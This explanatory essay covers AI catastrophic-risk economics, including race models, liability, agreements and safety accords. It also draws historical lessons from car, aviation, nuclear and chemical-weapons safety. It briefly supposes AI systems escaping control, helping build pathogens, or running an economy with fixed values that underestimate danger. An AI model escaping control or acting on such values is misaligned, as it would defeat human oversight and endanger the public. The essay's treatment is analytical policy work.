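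The philosopher David Thorstad objected to a 2020 version of the model because it treated consumption as the source of the risk. *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains that he thought technology was the more plausible source, in which case getting richer gives no strong reason to expect less danger. The 2024 paper makes the hazard depend on technology, and its authors believe this answers his objection.

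American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of national income per head. Jones's 2025 model divides the risk into a part that money can't remove and a part that shrinks as spending rises. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years and half of it is removable. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

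Jones then ran the model ten million times with different inputs. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of national income, with no value placed on future generations. In a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The case for spending therefore depends on having effective ways to reduce the risk.

These are estimates of what people ought to pay. For actual spending, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risks of every kind. They think this greatly understates the true effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work on smaller disasters that also reduces the larger risks. Even so, $100 million is a small fraction of 1 percent of American national income, which is nearly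 $300 billion.

Part of the explanation is who makes the decisions in the models. Jones uses a "representative agent", an average person who decides for everybody. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a planner who sets policy for the whole of civilisation. Nobody in either model can profit from the technology and leave someone else with the risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an economy that AI runs, where humans might not make the decision. If the AI's values became fixed before anyone realised that growth was raising the risk, it might underestimate the danger and do too little about it.

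### Who pays when nobody decides for everyone?

Pichai saw this difficulty. He told Fridman that an organisation can achieve almost anything if it aligns its people's incentives, but that "it's very tough to organize all of humanity that way".

The first obstacle is an externality: an AI company bears only a small part of the harm its models could do. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a next model with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The company's expected loss is $10 billion. If that risk is valued at $100,000 per person, the loss to some 340 million Americans is $34 trillion. A company that considers only its own value would refuse to spend $20 billion to remove the risk, although the public would gain more than a thousand times that amount. Jones leaves this externality out of his model, but he writes in his conclusion that the AI companies' actions clearly have "huge externalities".

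Safety from extinction is hard for the public to buy because it is a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the researcher Jason Matheny's argument that extinction risks are market failures, since an individual gets "no perceptible benefit" from investing in reducing them. Someone who gives up a holiday to donate $1,000 changes the odds by an amount too small to notice. Countries are also tempted to let others pay, since reducing the risk is a global public good. For that reason, a set of research notes, *existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, doubts that actual spending is anywhere near the best level.

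A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected to the growth model, arguing that fear of conquest, or of falling behind a rival, can drive people to build dangerous technology however rich they are. To see how this works between companies, suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful or both rush, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has a 90% chance of winning. Each firm that rushes adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table gives a firm's expected winnings.

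| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm is careful | 50 | 8 |
| Firm rushes | 72 | 30 |

Each firm does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and expect 30, when each could have had 50 if neither rushed. This happens even though both firms know the exact risk and count their own ruin as a loss.

Pichai's mechanism does operate in this example, but caution becomes the better choice only when each rushing firm adds more than about 44 percentage points to the risk. Just below that level, both firms still rush, and the chance of catastrophe is almost 90 percent.

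*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. According to the abstract, the danger can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also grows as teams learn more about each other.

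In a laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players reacted to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This suggests that people cut safety in response to their position in the race, and not only because they like risk. But players in a game don't risk their lives or answer to a board, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real company. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expected competition to make firms release models even when they know that severe harm is probable.

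*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, estimates how much a race between three AI companies might matter. The companies start with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and work toward one that surpasses human experts in every field. If they race, the paper estimates that they get there in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each may put into making models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 percent. The extra time lowers the risk because safety research accumulates before the most dangerous models arrive.

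The figures of 18 months and 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition to make companies in the model choose that speed, so the model can't show that real companies would. It does estimate the size of the gap between racing and a common rule if the scenario is right.

It also shows that paying for safety may not be enough while the race continues. If every company had to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, the risk in the race would fall from 75 to only about 54 percent. Safety work uses chips that a company could otherwise use to serve customers and train better models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) looks at a single regulated company and takes the chips for safety work from those that serve customers. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent if customers give up 11.5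 percent of the service they would otherwise get during the period and the company does more of the safety work early.

### What could change the incentives?

Liability is the standard remedy for an externality. In the two-firm example, a charge of more than 22 on rushing would give caution the higher payoff whatever the rival did. But a lawsuit after the catastrophe would collect nothing, because the firm would already have lost everything and there might be no court. Even a survivable disaster can cost more than the company is worth. So the charge has to come beforehand, as an insurance premium or a tax, or from lawsuits over smaller failures that have the same cause. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. That would make rushing more expensive and fund a public good, but it would charge careful and careless users alike.

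One expert in the 2026 survey suggested that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and police each other through it. The mutual could set minimum standards and share safety research. Its members would know far more about AI than an ordinary insurer does, and they would have to pay for each other's mistakes. But they might be tempted to set standards that suit themselves, and a developer that refused to join would not be bound by its rules.

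Reputation and paying customers can have the same effect without any law, since a bank, for example, won't pay for an agent that loses its money. Suppose buyers value reliability so much that a firm rushing alone wins only 60 percent of the time. It then expects to win 48, less than the 50 it gets by being careful, and caution is also better if the rival rushes. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *ai arms race* similarly replied to the race model that teams must make their AI safe in at least some respects for it to work in the real world.

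But customers can reward companies only for safety they can judge. They can compare how often two models make accounting mistakes, but not how likely each is to help build a pathogen or escape control.

Agreements address the race directly, and only a handful of companies would need to sign. In the two-firm example, each firm gains 20 if both are careful, so both have a reason to agree. But each gains another 22 by breaking the agreement. Companies that deal with each other for years can punish a cheat by rushing too, but that works only if they find out in time.

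*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms can slow down without government intervention. In its model, disaster becomes possible once AI capabilities exceed what safety research can handle. The results, as Gan summarizes them, partly support Pichai, because perpetual racing is sustainable only when the risk is low. But two evenly matched firms pause only if they are not too far beyond the safe level; otherwise they race. This is probably because each further step adds less danger, while safety research would take longer to catch up. The chance to cooperate may therefore pass before the danger is obvious to everyone.

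Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Both can be right, because a team that learns it is behind in a single race has more reason to cut corners, while firms in a lasting agreement can use the same information to catch a firm that cheats.

In the most recent agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) committed to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. He concludes that it won't slow the race, although the audits may lower the risk in other ways. In his model, one company's restraint, such as the pauses some developers took in 2026, achieves much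 less than a rule that binds every company, because the others slow down only partly.

Gan's model also unexpectedly supports openness. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research to themselves, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publishing everything immediately would also require companies to give up the lead they are racing for, so they would probably need a binding agreement.

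## How did cars and aircraft become safer, and how long did it take?

Zuckerberg, Gates and Huang all compared AI with cars or aircraft, and both became far safer, though at different speeds and under different rules. Americans had been driving for almost seventy years before the federal government set safety standards for cars. The government began certifying aircraft and licensing pilots in the 1920s, when hardly anyone had flown.

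### Deaths per mile and deaths in total

Road safety is usually measured in deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled. In the table, the figures up to 2021 come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, projected the 2025 figures in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

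| Year | US road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 15.12 |
| 1940 | 32,914 | 10.89 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.24 |
| 1960 | 36,399 | 5.06 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 1990 | 44,599 | 2.08 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
| 2010 | 32,999 | 1.11 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
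| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The death rate per mile driven on American roads fell by 95 percent between 1921 and 2025. Yet nearly three times as many people died in 2025 as in 1921, because Americans drove about 60 times as far. Annual deaths have exceeded 30,000 every year since 1946 and peaked in 1972.

The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, which uses a slightly different count, reports a peak of 30.8 deaths per 100,000 people in 1937 and a rate of 13.4 in 2023, a fall of 56 percent. A technology can become much safer per use and still kill more people if its use grows enough.

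The improvement was also uneven. FHWA's fatality rate roughly doubled between 1904 and 1909, although mileage figures that old are rough. It rose again in the early 1960s and during the Covid-19 pandemic. It has since fallen, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, the second-lowest for any half-year.

### How long each safeguard took

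In September 1899 an electric taxi struck Henry Bliss as he stepped off a New York streetcar. He is the first person known to have died in a car accident in the United States. The lags below are measured from his death.

| Safeguard | First appeared | Lag | Compulsory nationwide | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving licence | 1903 | 4 years | 1954 | 55 years |
| Electric traffic signal | 1914 | 15 years | not applicable | |
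| Three-point seat belt | 1959 | 60 years | 1968 (shoulder belts in front seats) | 69 years |
| Federal vehicle safety law | 1966 | 67 years | 1966 | 67 years |
| Airbag in a car on sale | 1973 | 74 years | 1997 (new cars) | 98 years |
| Law to wear a seat belt | 1984 | 85 years | never | |

Cities and states could act quickly on their own. Cleveland put up its electric signal, and Massachusetts and Missouri began to license drivers in 1903. But some states licensed drivers without testing them. South Dakota, the last state to introduce licences, did not examine drivers until 1959, so it took about 60 years for every state to require the driving test that Huang wants for self-driving cars.

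For some of these safeguards, it is fairer to count from the first clear warning or workable idea than from 1899, when nobody could have fitted an airbag. Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who repaired the faces of people thrown against dashboards, described these injuries in a medical journal in 1937 and pressed carmakers to redesign their interiors. The first federal standards took effect 31 years later. The inventor John Hetrick patented an airbag in 1953, 44 years before every new car had to have one. The Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed the three-point belt in 1959, and Volvo let other carmakers use the patent freely, but no American state required people to wear a belt until 1984, 25 years after Bohlin's design.

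Old cars add a further delay. Carnegie Mellon University (2021) reports that cars can stay on the road for 15 to 20 years, and that about 13 percent of American vehicles still had no airbags in 2010. Consumer Reports' *Lives expected to be saved by equipping existing auto safety technologies* estimates that safety equipment already on the market would save 16,800 to 20,500 lives a year if every vehicle had it. That is around half of all road deaths. Getting a safety invention into every car often took much longer than inventing it.

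FHWA's yearly figures add up to almost 1.6 million Americans killed in road crashes from 1900 to the end of 1967, just before the first federal standards took effect.

### Carmakers and Ralph Nader

For most of that time, the car industry blamed crashes on drivers and roads, and believed that safety did not sell. Ford advertised padded dashboards and optional belts on its 1956 models, and Chevrolet outsold it that year. Carmakers took this as proof, although historians doubt that the safety campaign was the cause. Buyers could judge a car's looks in the showroom, but not how it would behave in a crash.

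The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked carmakers in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), a book best known for its criticism of the Chevrolet Corvair. According to ABC 17 News, he also blamed the government for standards so lax that drivers had to be perfect to avoid an accident. General Motors, which made the Corvair, had private detectives investigate him. The company's president apologised before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966, and the scandal gave car safety more publicity than the book had. President Johnson signed the federal safety law that September.

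The law shifted some of the responsibility for safety from drivers to manufacturers. The government could now set standards for every new vehicle, and manufacturers had to tell owners about safety defects. Government tests later found that the Corvair handled about as well as similar cars of its time, so Nader's most famous charge was weak. But he was right that manufacturers could build cars in which people survived crashes.

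Manufacturers fought airbags for longer. The government first proposed a rule in 1969, and the Reagan administration dropped the requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in 1981. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the administration had done so without good reason, and said the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". In 1984 the Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic belts, but promised to cancel the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Carmakers promptly paid for a campaign for such laws. New York passed the first one that year, for front seats only, and most states followed, though New Hampshire still has no such law for adults.

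The carmakers' motive was to avoid airbags, but their campaign probably saved lives anyway. It also depended on a threat from the regulator.

### How many lives did the rules save?

Federal vehicle safety standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019, according to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*. If so, more than twice as many people would have died on the roads in 2019 without the standards.

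That total includes the effect of equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates this from the effect of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). It does so using the share of new cars that already had a safety feature just before NHTSA proposed to require it. If 30 percent had the feature then and all cars have it later, the paper counts 30 percent as voluntary and credits the other 70 percent to the rule. By this method, the rules account for 27,723 of the lives saved in 2019 and for 63 percent of the monetary value of all benefits since 1968.

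The method assumes that, without a rule, makers would never have gone beyond 30 percent. Some surely would have, so the rules may deserve less credit. Other errors understate the rules' effect. Simons and colleagues point out that some early voluntary equipment may not have met the later standard, and a maker may fit something "voluntarily" because it expects a rule. Even on the regulator's own count, more than a third of the benefit came from voluntary action, which supports the case for distributed invention.

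The cost of the added safety equipment was modest relative to its benefits. The average new car in 2019 carried $2,428 worth of safety equipment beyond what was standard in 1965, and the rules accounted for about two-thirds of that. Much of this equipment helps only if people use it. Simons and colleagues attribute part of the growing benefit to more people wearing seat belts, since the belts had been in cars all along.

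The economist Sam Peltzman questioned whether safety regulation reduced road deaths in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that drivers who feel safer will drive faster or less carefully, because they accept some risk to arrive sooner. He used figures from before the 1966 law to project the death rate without regulation, and found that the actual rate was about the same. Fewer people died inside cars than he had projected, but more pedestrians did. On this view, the rules had moved some of the danger from drivers to pedestrians.

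The long-run figures partly support him. The death rate per mile fell by an average of 3.2 percent a year from 1921 to 1966 and 2.7 percent a year from 1966 to 2025. Those averages alone give no sign that a major safety law came into force. But the rate was rising before the law, from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, and the earlier decline might not have resumed without it. Early gains may also have been easier to make than later ones.

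Later research has weakened Peltzman's case. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that introduced belt laws at different times, and reported in 2003 that the laws reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant increase among pedestrians and others outside them. Drivers may offset some of a safeguard's benefit, but they now seem unlikely to offset all of it. Peltzman's objection still matters when counting lives saved, because comparing similar crashes with and without a belt would miss any extra crashes that happen because belted drivers take more risks.

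Safer cars account for only part of the improvement. NHTSA estimates that occupants of the average vehicle in 2012 had a 56 percent lower risk of death than those in the average vehicle of the late 1950s. Over about the same period, the death rate per mile fell by 79 percent. If both figures are right, better roads, emergency medicine, action against drunk driving and other changes roughly halved the risk again. This estimate is rough because the 56 percent figure leaves out pedestrians.

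### Who had to give way

According to Boak, Huang said the world adapted to cars by changing its norms and stopping children from playing in the street. This account leaves out how hard people fought over whose norms would change. In the early 1920s, most people killed by cars in American cities were pedestrians, and many were children. The historian Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008) describes how more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition in 1923 to require a device in every car that limited it to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it.

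The industry then promoted controlling pedestrians instead. It popularised the word "jaywalker" ("jay" was slang for an ignorant country person) and backed laws that confined people to crossings. Los Angeles adopted strict rules in 1925 and other cities copied them. These rules probably saved lives, but many of the people who lost the use of the street had never bought a car. Few of the safeguards in the table above were designed to protect pedestrians, and the U.S. Department of Transportation notes that people outside vehicles have made up a growing share of road deaths in recent years.

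Society can also protect pedestrians by restricting drivers. Bernardi and colleagues attribute the long fall in Britain's pedestrian deaths partly to speed limits and safety campaigns, as well as to people taking more care.

### Why flying became safer faster

Zuckerberg's claim that people built planes first and took care of flight safety afterwards is true of the invention but not of mass air travel. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, a passenger first died in an aeroplane crash in 1908, and Congress passed a federal safety law only 18 years later, in 1926. Leaders of the aviation industry had asked for the law because they thought the public would not fly in large numbers until the government made flying safer. Carmakers had much less reason to ask for rules, because their customers kept buying cars and blamed other drivers for crashes.

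Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight will die on it. MIT News reports their worldwide results in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

| Period | Death risk per boarding |
| --- | --- |
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
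| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell to about a thirty-ninth of its earlier level, a decline of roughly 7 percent a year. US airlines improved even faster for a time. In the late 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, aimed to cut the fatality rate by 80 percent by 2007. NEXTOR (2019), a university research group on aviation, finds that the risk of death per boarding fell by 98 percent between 1994–96 and 2007–15, to 1 in 127 million.

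Barnett credits technology, training and government agencies, though the study is mainly about the trend, not its causes. Following what happens to a fault makes the agencies' role clearer.

Aircraft safety starts with certification, in which the manufacturer has to show a regulator that a new type of aircraft is safe before an airline can carry passengers in it. A failure that would destroy the plane must be "extremely improbable", which engineers commonly take to mean less than once in a billion hours of flight. Manufacturers have to anticipate failures to meet this standard, which is why aircraft have the redundant systems that Huang admires.

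Some faults are found only after an aircraft enters service. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air within three months of each other. British investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as a series of flights would, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Other manufacturers could then design against the same weakness. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It has been fully independent since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA as well as airlines and manufacturers. It can't issue rules, so it has to persuade the FAA to act.

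Flight recorders give crash investigators evidence beyond the wreckage, which is otherwise often all they have. The Australian scientist David Warren worked on the Comet crashes and realised how useful a recording of the pilots' last words would be. Many pilots disliked the idea because they thought employers would use the recordings to spy on them. American regulators required large airliners to carry flight data recorders from the late 1950s and cockpit voice recorders from the 1960s, whether or not their crews approved.

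Waiting for a crash is still a poor way to find a fault that somebody already knows about. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's. In 1976 the government set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. NASA, the space agency, runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. The FAA generally waives penalties for honest mistakes if the pilot reports them promptly.

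Regulators then have to get the fix into vehicles already in use. They can order airlines to change every aircraft of a type, and a plane that doesn't comply can't legally fly. Car owners face less pressure, and about a third of recalled American vehicles went unrepaired in the early 2010s. But aviation can be slow too. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, but large American airliners didn't have to carry a device that warns pilots of other planes until the early 1990s, after another collision and an act of Congress.

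Countries agreed in 1944 to set common standards through what became the International Civil Aviation Organization. These standards help airlines in one country learn from crashes in another, but they don't make all countries equally safe. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by safety record, and in 2018–2022 the risk of death per boarding in the least safe group was 36.5 times that in the safest. Airlines everywhere buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so much of the gap must come from maintenance, training and supervision. Even so, an earlier study by Barnett found that flying in the riskier countries is now safer than it was in the leading countries a few decades ago.

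### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the plane hit the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

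Quick objected to Huang that a plane cannot decide to fly itself into the ground. MCAS, an automatic system designed to help, had no intentions, but both crews died trying to counteract it.

The FAA had certified the aircraft, but it delegates much of this work to the manufacturer's employees because a regulator can't easily match the staff and knowledge of a company that builds airliners. This reasoning is close to Huang's claim that only the industry knows how to make AI safe. But those employees depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the arrangement created conflicts of interest and that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. Important FAA officials did not know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The company also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and worked hard to spare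 airlines the cost of simulator training.

The first crash should have been enough to ground the MAX. FAA analysts estimated afterwards that the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. The FAA sent pilots a warning and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. China and many other countries then grounded the MAX before the United States did, and American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegating safety certification to manufacturers.

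Barnett and Reig Torra's figures for 2018–2022 include both 737 MAX crashes and still show that flying became safer overall. But the crashes are counted under Indonesia and Ethiopia, which are in the study's least safe group of countries, so the excellent American safety record does not reflect this failure of American design and regulation.

### What the two successes had in common

Cars and aircraft failed often, and society could see the failures and survive them. About 100 people still die on American roads every day, so researchers can compare states and find out within a few years whether a new law works. The deadliest accident in aviation, a collision between two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Airlines learned from it and changed how crews talk to each other and to controllers.

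Investigators could usually find the cause too. A wreck stays where it fell, and metal that cracks in one aircraft will crack in another of the same design. As crashes became rare, investigators had to learn more from events that did no harm. The two safer groups of countries had only seven accidents with passenger deaths between 2018 and 2022, too few to show where the next danger lies. Reports of near misses provide some of the information that crashes used to.

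Cars and aircraft also had regulators that could keep an unsafe product off the market, and both had decades to improve. A risk that halves every ten years, the pace Barnett describes, takes about 66 years to fall to a hundredth of its starting level. At the average pace of improvement on American roads since 1921, the same reduction takes about 155 years.

Much of the invention happened without a central plan, including Bohlin's belt, Hetrick's airbag, Warren's recorder and Cleveland's traffic signal. Straith and Nader complained on their own initiative, the aviation industry wanted rules, and carmakers fitted some safety equipment before anyone required it. These safeguards became universal mainly through law, which required belts and airbags in every new car and recorders in every airliner, got most Americans to buckle up, and barred uncertified aircraft from flying. Near-miss reporting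 combines voluntary action with regulation, since pilots volunteer the reports under a promise of leniency that only the regulator could make.

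## What does the record of technologies with military or criminal uses show?

Most car and air crashes are accidents. With a dual-use technology, society also has to stop people who intend harm, hide what they are doing and look for ways around each safeguard. Gates credited the non-proliferation regime with preventing nuclear war, and Huang cited the agreements on chemicals and nuclear technology. These controls are a closer comparison for safeguards against AI misuse than seat belts are, and their record is more mixed.

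### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than 60 years later there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

Kennedy's forecast was conditional, and governments acted on the fear behind it by negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without bombs promised not to get them. In return, they got access to nuclear energy and a commitment from the five recognised nuclear-armed states to negotiate disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency use seals, cameras and measurements to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material. They can do this because a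 bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large industrial plant. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason more countries did not build nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build a bomb, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programs. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but broke the treaty's rules, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

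Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some of the work took place at a site that inspectors visited regularly, but they missed it because they checked only what Iraq declared. They discovered the full programme after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war. The agency then drew up a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though each country can choose whether to accept it. Inspectors learned from the failure, but they were lucky that Iraq started a war before it had a bomb.

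Limiting the number of nuclear states also did little to stop existing weapons from going off by mistake.

| Date | What went wrong | What prevented disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1961 | An American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs | In one bomb, a single low-voltage switch, according to a 1969 government assessment |
| October 1962 | American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, whose captain reportedly wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo | Another officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, is said to have calmed him |
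| November 1979 | A simulated Soviet attack appeared on live American warning screens | Officers checked other sensors and found no missiles |
| September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false |

In 1979 one set of sensors exposed the error of another, which is how Huang says an airliner's safeguards work. Petrov had less evidence. He reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, and later said it was lucky that he was on shift. Historians disagree about how close these events came to war. Petrov could not launch anything, and Soviet leaders would probably have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack. Even so, two of the four outcomes may have depended on who happened to be present.

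Governments responded to such dangers. The United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, and after the Cuban missile crisis it set up a direct communications line with the Soviet Union. But no country has tested these safeguards in a nuclear war, so the absence of such a war is weaker evidence that safeguards work than the fall in air crashes is.

### Nuclear power

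Power reactors have a separate record, which better supports the optimists' view. The research site Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from accidents, compared with about 25 for coal. The worst accident, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. United Nations agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation.

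One of the more useful safeguards came from the nuclear power industry itself. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect each other's plants. Its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. Each utility had a reason to care about the others' safety because the owners knew that another accident anywhere might close every reactor in the country. AI companies might be in the same position after a disaster, but the utilities already had a strict federal regulator and rarely competed for customers.

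Owners can still ignore a known danger. In 2008 the operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike it. The operator had not built the necessary defences when a tsunami of about that height hit the plant in 2011. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from the resulting accident, and the evacuation contributed to more than 2,000 deaths.

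### Chemical weapons

Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, and a 1925 treaty banned its use in war. But countries could keep their stocks, and nobody inspected them. Iraq broke the ban in the 1980s, killing thousands of Iranians and Kurds, and suffered little punishment at the time.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession as well. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch members destroy their stocks. They also visit ordinary chemical plants, because some ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make products such as pesticides and ink. Chemical companies helped negotiators work out how to inspect a factory without exposing its trade secrets.

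In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. This was 16 years after the original deadline, but no other treaty has eliminated an entire declared class of weapons of mass destruction. Gas was easier to give up because it had limited military value, since soldiers can wear masks and the wind can change. Governments may be less willing to give up a technology they expect to win wars with.

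Members may also hide what they have. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in September 2017. Less than six months later, according to Britain, Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent. He survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after coming into contact with the poison months later. Members added Novichok agents to the convention's control lists only after the attack, in 2019. North Korea, which never joined, is widely blamed for murdering its leader's half-brother with the nerve agent VX in 2017.

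Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material. In 2017 a joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW, the body that oversees the convention, blamed the Syrian government for a new sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Russia, a powerful ally of Syria, vetoed the renewal of the inquiry's mandate that year.

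Terrorists have done less damage than many people feared, partly because they lacked skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and its own factory. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least 13 people, but the sarin was impure and the cult spread it crudely. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 hurt no one because it was a harmless strain used in vaccines. Treaties had little to do with either outcome. If AI supplies the expertise that such groups lack, they become more dangerous.

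### Asilomar and the Soviet programme

The best-known case of scientists restraining themselves before anyone got hurt comes from biology. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and spread cancer. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, those colleagues did.

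About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the research. They matched precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk work needed ordinary care, and riskier work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, turned these precautions into binding guidelines for its grantees in 1976, then relaxed them as evidence grew that the risks were small. No known epidemic has come from this research.

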